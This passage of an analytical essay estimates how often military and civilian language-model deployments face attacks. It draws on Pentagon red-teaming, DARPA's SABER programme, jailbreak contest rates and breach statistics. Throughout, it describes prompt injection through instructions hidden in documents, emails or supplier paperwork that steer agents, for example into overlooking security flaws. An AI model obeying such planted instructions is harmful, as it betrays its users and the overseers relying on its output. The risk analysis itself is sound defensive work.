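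The 800 findings average about four per participant, but the attack success rate can't be calculated because the Pentagon did not publish the number of attempts. Participants also had instructions to imitate ordinary medical work. A biased answer to a doctor's normal question is a real fault, but it is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do. An earlier round in spring 2024 offered a cash bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The bounty may have attracted people more interested in breaking the models.

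SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the programme closest to a simulated enemy attack, but it targets AI-enabled vehicles and drones rather than chatbots. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, is building a team for the programme to carry out the attacks. ExecutiveGov reports that the team will combine physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare against systems that the military could field within one to three years. The work is due to last about two years, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

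DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that testers will get different amounts of information about each system. This will let DARPA measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, which the public chatbot contests rarely did. The testers will also have to deal with several sensors at once, since fooling a vehicle's camera may achieve little if its laser scanner still works.

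DARPA started the SABER programme because researchers had mostly tested attacks on AI systems in simulations or controlled physical settings. In its description of the programme, DARPA concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Sensor-based weapons also face jamming and deception, which counting prompts cannot measure.

### No published count of attacks

Nobody appears to have published a count of attempted or successful attacks on military language models. The available statements are much vaguer. Chaillan's "so many" refers to one supplier. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning for state and local governments, reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and break into systems. This shows interest in government targets but not how often military ones are attacked.

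The Pentagon could publish at least part of the answer, because it already counts GenAI.mil's prompts. It has released the total but not the number its safeguards blocked. Even that number would exclude ordinary questions that spies ask through stolen accounts, and it would include careless prompts from staff. Hidden instructions would be even harder to count. If 500 staff upload the same brochure containing hidden instructions, the Pentagon could count one attack or 500, and the log would list 500 people who did nothing wrong.

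## Which deployments face more in total

Nobody has published a count of attacks on military language models, so a comparison with civilian ones has to combine a few measured figures with many assumptions. Some of the results hold even if those assumptions are far off, but others change when a single assumption changes.

This comparison covers three deployments, because civilian chatbots and civilian agents are attacked in different ways. A public chatbot of ChatGPT's size receives hostile prompts directly from its users. A civilian agent reads web pages, emails and files for its users, and attackers hide instructions in that material. A military chatbot like GenAI.mil takes prompts only from staff, so an outsider needs a stolen account or a document that a staff member will upload.

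### Three deployments on three measures

The table gives figures for one day and counts each hostile prompt, page or file as one attempt. Harm is in arbitrary units, with the average successful attempt against the public chatbot causing 1 unit.

| | Public chatbot | Civilian agent | Military chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2.5 billion prompts (measured, mid-2025) | 100 million pages, emails and files (assumed) | 2.9 million prompts (estimated) |
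| Hostile share | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 (assumed) |
| Attempts | 2.5 million (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) | 29 (estimated) |
| Chance of success | 0.001% (assumed) | 0.5% (measured in a contest) | 0.5% (assumed) |
| Expected failures | 25 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Harm per success | 1 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) |
| Expected harm | 25 | 50 | 14 |

The figure of 2.5 million attempts comes from the middle of the range estimated earlier for ChatGPT. If people typically send five prompts per attempt, the true number is closer to 500,000, but this would not change any ranking by attempts.

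Graham reported more than 2 million users of the military chatbot in one week. The estimate of 2.9 million prompts a day combines that measured figure with an assumption that each user sends ten prompts a week. The assumption is probably too high, since the 57 million prompts reported in May work out at about two a week for each person who had ever used the platform.

The estimates of the civilian agent's traffic and hostile share are the weakest figures in the table. Microsoft (2026) warns that attackers already target AI systems and can use them to run malicious commands, steal computing capacity and extract data. But nobody appears to have published how often an ordinary web page or email contains instructions meant for an agent.

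The 0.5% failure rate used for the agent is the rate at which contestants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% of the time. At that rate, the agent would fail 85 times a day, much more often than the public chatbot. The choice of model alone can therefore determine which of the two civilian deployments fails more often. GenAI.mil launched with a version of Gemini, and at 8.5% the military chatbot would fail about 2.4 times a day, roughly a tenth as often as the public one.

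The 0.001% chance of success assumed for the public chatbot is loosely based on Anthropic's bounty, in which participants sent 198,000 queries and found one serious jailbreak of the production system. Most hostile prompts ask for something milder and less well guarded. If a rude poem counts as a failure, the chance of success might be 1% and the chatbot would fail 25,000 times a day, but the average failure would do far less harm. Because a broader definition of failure tends to raise the chance of success and lower the average harm, it changes expected harm somewhat less than it changes the number of failures.

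### The break-even point

The military total is easy to reproduce:

2,000,000 users × 10 prompts a week ÷ 7 days ÷ 100,000 ≈ 29 attempts a day

The public chatbot receives about 87,500 times as many attempts as the military deployment. For the two to face equal expected harm, an attempt on the military deployment would have to be more likely to succeed, do more harm when it succeeds, or both, by factors that multiply to about 87,500.

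No attempt can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a higher chance of success can close the whole gap only if attacks on the public chatbot almost never work. If a public attempt has a 0.001% chance of success, a military one would need an 87.5% chance. If the public attempt has a 0.01% chance, even a military attack that always works is only 10,000 times as likely to succeed, and it would also have to do almost nine times as much harm to close the gap.

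With the chances in the table, an attempt on the military deployment is 500 times as likely to succeed as one on the public chatbot. A success would also have to do 175 times as much harm for the two to have equal expected harm. The figure in the table is 100 times, so expected harm is slightly higher for the public chatbot.

Each row below changes one assumption to raise the military chatbot's total relative to the public chatbot's, and shows the public chatbot's total divided by the military chatbot's. A value below 1 means the military chatbot's total is larger.

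| Change | Attempts | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87,500 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Public hostile prompts fall to 250,000 a day | 8,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Military users rise to 3 million | 58,300 | 117 | 1.17 |
| Military users send 100 prompts a week | 8,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Military hostile share rises to 1 in 10,000 | 8,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Public chance of success falls to 0.0001% | 87,500 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
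| Military chance of success rises to 5% | 87,500 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Harm per military success rises to 1,000 | 87,500 | 175 | 0.18 |

The number of military users can't increase tenfold, because only about 3 million military and civilian workers have access to GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). That increase is the only change in the table that leaves all three rankings the same. Every other change reverses only the ranking by expected harm.

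The public chatbot's lead in attempts is hard to overturn. If all four assumptions behind the number of attempts were wrong in the direction that narrows the gap, the public chatbot would still receive 58 times as many as the military one. If Pentagon staff were just as hostile as the general public, it would receive 875 times as many, because it handles far more prompts. Its lead in expected failures is easier to reverse, but that would still take three tenfold errors in the same direction.

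The gap in attempts would probably be wider between whole sectors than between single products. Other public chatbots have very large audiences, and many companies run their own agents. Other armed forces use language models too, but matching the attempts on one public chatbot would take 87,500 platforms like GenAI.mil.

Averages of this kind can still miss most of the harm. Suppose an intelligence service mounts one well-prepared campaign a month against the military chatbot, with a 50% chance of success and a harm of 10,000 units. This adds 0.03 attempts and 164 units of harm a day, more than eleven times the military total in the first table. The public chatbot can also have rare disasters. If one in a thousand of its 25 daily failures gave someone usable help with a weapon, also with a harm of 10,000, its daily total would rise by 250. For either chatbot, a few events that nobody has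 measured could cause more harm than all the others combined.

### Who is behind ordinary breaches

Companies and governments have counted attacks on conventional computer networks for decades, and those counts offer a partial check on these guesses. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers more than 31,000 incidents from late 2024 to late 2025, defined as events that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, in which an unauthorised person definitely obtained data.

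Outsiders were behind 88% of the breaches. Organised crime was involved in 87% of those and state-affiliated groups in 15%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of the full report by the security company Positive Technologies. Organised crime thus appears in nearly six times as many breaches as state-affiliated groups do. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some breaches involved both.

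Microsoft's figures suggest a wider gap. Of attacks with a known motive, at least 52% were financially motivated and 4% aimed only at espionage, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). In Verizon's data, espionage accounts for 13%. Microsoft's espionage figure is lower partly because it excludes attacks that combined spying with another purpose. The two companies also see different victims, and Microsoft draws on incidents its own security teams investigated.

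These overall averages hide enormous differences between industries, and states clearly concentrate on some of them:

| Industry | Confirmed breaches | Financial motive | Espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 99% | 2% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 98% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 87% | 15% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 69% | 33% |
| Utilities | 597 | 36% | 71% |

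Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes vary between industries, so spies may seem to target power companies unusually often partly because some contributors specialise in such cases. Even so, the gap between 2% in healthcare and 71% in utilities is too large to dismiss easily.

### What published attack counts measure

Only a small share of attacks end in a breach. In its annual report on digital threats, Microsoft (2024) estimates that criminals and states attack its customers more than 600 million times a day, with methods including ransomware, phishing and attempts to take over accounts. A year later, the company reported blocking about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day. The two figures are not comparable, because the second counts only malware files that Microsoft had not seen before.

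DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, also publishes large numbers, and they are hard to reconcile. Its tools block 300 million malicious actions, log 800 million events and raise 10 million alerts every day, according to *DISA seeks automated tools to identify potential cyber threats, conduct analysis* (Johnson, 2019). That rate would mean 9 billion blocked actions a month, but Vice Admiral Nancy Norton, then the agency's director, spoke of roughly one billion defensive events a month, almost all of which DISA blocked automatically. According to the security news site HSToday, her staff stepped in for nearly 1,000 incidents, which is about one per million events.

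A later count has the same problem. Barlowe (2024), in *DISA J-6 Cyber Awareness Forum spotlights user vigilance*, quotes a general who put security events on the Pentagon network at nearly 700 million a day. The network's defences intercept hundreds of incoming threats an hour, or at most about 24,000 a day. That is at least 29,000 events for every threat intercepted, and many of those events may be harmless log entries.

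These units differ in what an attacker has to do to add one to the count:

- Sending one spam message to a million addresses can produce a million blocked emails.
- A scan checks whether a computer has an open connection or a known weakness. A single program can scan millions of machines without anyone choosing a victim.
- A breach requires an attacker to get in, obtain data and eventually come to an investigator's attention.

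In the terms used for language models, blocked emails and scans are rough counts of attempts (n), while breaches are closer to successes (n × p). Dividing breaches by attempts doesn't give a success rate, because the two counts don't cover the same attackers and victims. Counts of blocked attacks also exclude those that the defences missed, so better filters can raise the total while the number of attacks stays the same.

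The choice of unit can even produce a factor as large as the break-even figure of 87,500. Suppose state groups make 15% of successful break-ins and everyone else makes 85%. If states made 1% of all attempts, each of their attempts would be about 17 times as likely to succeed as anyone else's. For the factor to reach 87,500, states would have to make only about two of every million attempts. That would be roughly 1,200 a day out of the 600 million attacks Microsoft reports, which is not absurd if most of the rest are spam and automated password guesses.

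Counting a bored user's pasted jailbreak and a document that a spy spent weeks preparing as one attempt each will likewise make the spy look tens of thousands of times as effective. The gap reflects the choice of unit as much as the spy's skill, so nobody can rule out a factor of 87,500 just because it sounds large.

### What the analogy adds

Evidence from network security supports the idea that many low-effort attacks can coexist with a few skilled ones, and that the skilled ones account for a disproportionate share of the successes. It gives less support to the idea that sophistication predicts failure better overall, because organised criminals cause most breaches, often by exploiting known weaknesses that the victim has not fixed. Verizon finds that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical weaknesses that attackers were known to be exploiting.

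A high number of attacks on the Pentagon's network does not imply a high number on its chatbot, GenAI.mil, because outsiders can reach the network more easily. Anyone can email a military address, so military networks receive hostile traffic on a scale similar to civilian networks. Defense One (2018) reported that the Pentagon blocked 36 million malicious emails a day, about eleven for each of its 3.2 million email users. In 2015, only one in seven emails sent to those users was legitimate. The access rules for GenAI.mil keep almost all of these attackers out.

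That protection would weaken if the Pentagon let an AI agent read incoming mail. DISA's *Enterprise Email Security Gateway enhancements harmonize cybersecurity, user experience* describes a system that analyses about 1.6 billion emails a month and stops more than a billion threats. If each threat is one email, up to 600 million emails a month, or 20 million a day, go on to further checks or to an inbox. If one in 100,000 of these emails contained hidden instructions, an agent that read them all would face up to 200 attempts a day, about seven times the figure for the whole military chatbot. So the Pentagon can change its own n considerably by deciding what its models may read.

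### The case for civilian systems

The argument that civilian deployments face more pressure starts with the number of attempts, which is so much higher for them that the errors considered above can't remove the lead. A public chatbot also probably fails more often, and this would hold even if any two of the estimates were off by a factor of ten. A civilian agent can have several times as many failures as a military chatbot even if the two are equally vulnerable, because the agent reads more material from strangers.

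Civilian systems also attract many of the skilled attackers. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both used Claude, a commercial product, and most of the targets Anthropic described were outside the armed forces. A state that wants to use a chatbot for hacking has to get past a civilian developer's safeguards unless it chooses an open-weight model. Public chatbots therefore face mass jailbreaking as well as attacks from some of the state teams that might also attack military systems.

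This argument may rely on failures that hardly matter. Suppose that one hostile prompt in a thousand is a request for something dangerous, and that each of these has the same 0.001% chance of success. The public chatbot would have about nine dangerous failures a year. The military chatbot would have 52 if all its failures were dangerous, which would reverse the ranking.

The same filter should also apply to the military chatbot, because some of its 29 attempts would come from bored or curious staff. In Verizon's public-administration data, insiders were behind 44% of breaches, and their mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong person, were a major cause. If only one military attempt in ten had a dangerous purpose, the military chatbot would have about five dangerous failures a year, fewer than the public chatbot's nine. Both numbers depend on invented shares and are too close together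 to support either ranking.

Copied attempts weaken the case that civilian deployments face more in total a little further, because they make a first failure less likely than the total number of attempts suggests. But copying doesn't reduce the expected number of failures or the developer's work in screening every prompt.

### The case for military systems

Those who hold the opposite view can concede the number of attempts and base their case on harm instead. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA and the command that defends the Pentagon's networks, told a Senate subcommittee that these networks connect "the sensor to the shooter". In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Stanton (2026) also says that the outer defences stop many automated threats so that his best people can concentrate on targeted intrusions. On his account, machines can handle the bulk of hostile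 traffic, and the real risk comes from a few opponents pursuing a plan.

Stanton was asking Congress for continued support, and his testimony contains no attack counts. It also concerns the whole network, most of which doesn't involve language models. GenAI.mil mainly helps with paperwork, and a staff officer can notice a false statement before anyone acts on it.

The possible harm is growing as the Pentagon uses AI for more tasks. Edwards reports a trial in which AI agents automate parts of the authority-to-operate process, the security approval that software needs before the Pentagon can use it. If instructions hidden in a supplier's paperwork made an agent overlook a serious flaw, the damage could spread to every system that runs the software, though a person may still check each approval.

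Timing could increase the harm further. In an earlier hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds predicts that an attack on military networks will come before an attack anywhere else. An enemy with a working method may prefer to save it for that first attack.

An invented example shows how much more harm an attacker could do by choosing when to attack. Suppose that a false supply figure does 2 units of harm in an ordinary week and 2,000 in the first week of a war, and that a war starts in one week out of 500. An attack in a randomly chosen week does about 6 units of harm on average. An enemy that starts the war can attack in that first week and do 2,000 units, about 333 times as much. The daily averages in the earlier tables leave this out because they assume that the timing of attacks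 doesn't depend on what the target is doing.

A saved method may also stop working while the enemy waits. If each month brings a 10% chance that a new model, a patch or a change of settings breaks it, the method has a 28% chance of still working after a year, and the expected gain falls from 333 times to about 94. After five years the chance is 0.2%, and the enemy would have done better to use the method straight away. An enemy therefore gains most from choosing its moment if it already knows roughly when it will attack or can keep finding new methods.

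The strongest objection to the military case is that states also attack civilian infrastructure, where the stakes can also be high and the attackers patient. Espionage was a motive in 71% of the utility breaches in Verizon's data, a far higher share than in public administration, which covers government bodies in general. An intruder who breaks into a power company to spy may later be able to shut off its electricity, and can choose the moment as freely as one who attacks a military system. The outage could hit hospitals and military bases that depend on the same supply.

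Verizon's figures are weak evidence about language models because they describe break-ins to computer networks and do not show that anyone has attacked a utility's chatbot or agent. If utilities let agents read outside messages and control equipment, those agents could be as exposed to strangers as other civilian agents, with stakes as high as a military system's. In the first table, an agent with the same 1,000 attempts and 0.5% chance of success, but a harm of 100 per success, would face 500 units of expected harm a day. That is 35 times as much as the military chatbot and 20 times as much as the public one.
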